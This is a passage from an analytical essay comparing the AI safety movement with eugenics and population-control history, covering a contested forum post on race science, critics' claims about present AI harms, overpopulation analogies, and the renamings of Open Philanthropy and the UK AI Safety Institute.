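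Archived copies show that readers' votes put the post's score at minus 14 after two days and plus 23 a week later. It was still plus 18 in mid-March 2024, when a critic of the movement pointed it out on Twitter, and by the end of the month it was minus 16. The user then published a second post defending the use of *Mankind Quarterly*. In April, another pseudonymous user posted a warning about the sources' connections to white supremacists. An archived copy shows that warning's score at minus 17.

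Some commenters wanted the forum to exclude such posts, saying they drove away minorities, relied on bad evidence and had no plausible charitable use. Others preferred to answer the arguments and vote them down, and one thought the system had worked. The original author complained of a smear, saying the critic had quoted a passage about restricting births without making clear that the author opposed such restrictions. One commenter guessed that a "decently large minority" of the community believed in genetic racial differences in intelligence, but that only a tiny fraction were white nationalists.

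The commenter's estimate is a guess, and the scores don't measure how many people voted each way, because a strong vote from one established user could move a score by as much as nine points. Still, for more than four months, enough people on the movement's own site either supported the post or failed to object for its score to stay above zero. Nobody has shown that genes cause these differences between groups. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer has written that no valid scientific method exists for dividing such a difference between genes and environment.

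But the post was about human genetics, and many people in AI safety don't use the forum. To find out how common these beliefs are in the field, someone would have to survey its researchers and look at what its funders pay for.

### Harm done now

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a complaint that doesn't depend on eugenics. Critics say that the people most worried about extinction are the least likely to suffer from AI in the meantime, so they neglect the harm that algorithms do to minorities. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) goes further and argues that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not really include black people.

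Gebru and Torres list several harms, including the environmental cost of huge models, the exploitation of workers and the deception of users. These harms are serious, but a company interested only in profit could cause all of them. Companies building AI are mostly responsible for them, and part of the AI safety field wants those companies to stop. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, according to Brennan, so Torres is closer to Yudkowsky on the most important practical question than the paper might suggest.

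The better complaint is that AI safety helped create the AI companies. Gebru pointed out in the Truthdig discussion that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that those who talk most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. If so, the field has made the danger it warns about more likely. This charge deserves an answer about investments and products, because it has very little to do with Francis Galton's eugenics.

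Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data* (2025) traces methods instead of people, connecting the techniques eugenicists used to collect data and make predictions with those of today's technology companies. Data & Society discussed the book with Gebru and Torres at a public event. Tracing methods may be a more promising way to link the history to harm, because someone could check whether a particular system sorts people as the eugenicists did. But it would be a case against much of the technology industry, not AI safety in particular.

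### Comparisons with population policy

A few writers have compared fear of AI with fear of overpopulation. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* was written after Yudkowsky called for governments to be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". It compares his call to Paul Ehrlich's ideas, which it says governments adopted, leading to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. This greatly overstates Ehrlich's influence on both policies, a mistake Scott Alexander also made about India.

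*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb among catastrophes that never happened and treats warnings about AI as wrong. A list of failed predictions cannot show that the AI warnings are wrong, because it leaves out the warnings that proved right. One of its examples is a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, although covid-19 killed seven million by the paper's own figure.

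Neither compares how the two fields changed their names and messages, so the comparison that follows is new. The differences matter more than the similarities. AI safety has never run a programme like mass sterilization, set a quota for operations, or tried to decide who may have children. Any rules it has apply mainly to companies and computers.

The population movement did not begin with force either, though some of its early leaders were willing to accept it in other countries. Torres sees a similar danger in longtermism, and asks what could be "off the table" for someone who believes that paradise is at stake. Brennan replies that there is little evidence that anyone has acted on longtermism's grimmer thought experiments. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky proposed enforcing an international treaty, using the kind of calculation that nuclear powers have made since 1945.

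Brennan is right that Torres has not given evidence of extreme behaviour. But an airstrike can kill people, and a forecast of extinction can make almost any measure look mild, as Ehrlich's forecast of famine did. Thailand's voluntary programme showed that even a sincere forecast of disaster does not make force necessary. Anyone who proposes an extreme measure against AI should have to show that milder ones would fail, however likely the disaster is.

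### What changed with the names

Population organizations often changed their names without changing much else, or changed their purpose years before or after the name. In AI safety, the Singularity Institute is an early example of a name changing years after the purpose. Yudkowsky had become more worried about AI in the early 2000s, but the institute did not become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until 2013. To tell whether a new name reflects a wider change, we can check whether the organization's goals, measures of success, funders or decision-makers changed too.

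In November 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It said its mission was the same and the new name suited its plan to work with more donors. The "co" stood for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness. Most of its money had come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but it said other donors had given more than $100 million through it in 2024. It kept the same chief executive and still chose grants by how much good it expected each dollar to do.

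Only the funders were changing, and that had begun before the new name. The renaming isn't evidence of a disguise, because the organization openly said its purpose was the same, and the old name had mentioned neither effective altruism nor AI. But the renaming doesn't rebut Gebru and Torres's charge either. More donors could make AI safety less dependent on one couple's priorities, but only if the new donors have real influence over where the money goes. The population field developed a similar dependence on the Gates Foundation.

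The British government changed more when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and it set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse. Ministers said the institute would not focus on free speech or on bias, which Gebru had become known for studying. The state still funded the institute and ministers were still in charge, but its goals had become narrower.

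Feminists who had attacked population programmes helped write the new agreement at Cairo. The critics of AI safety, and the people they say AI is harming, had no comparable role in either of these renamings.
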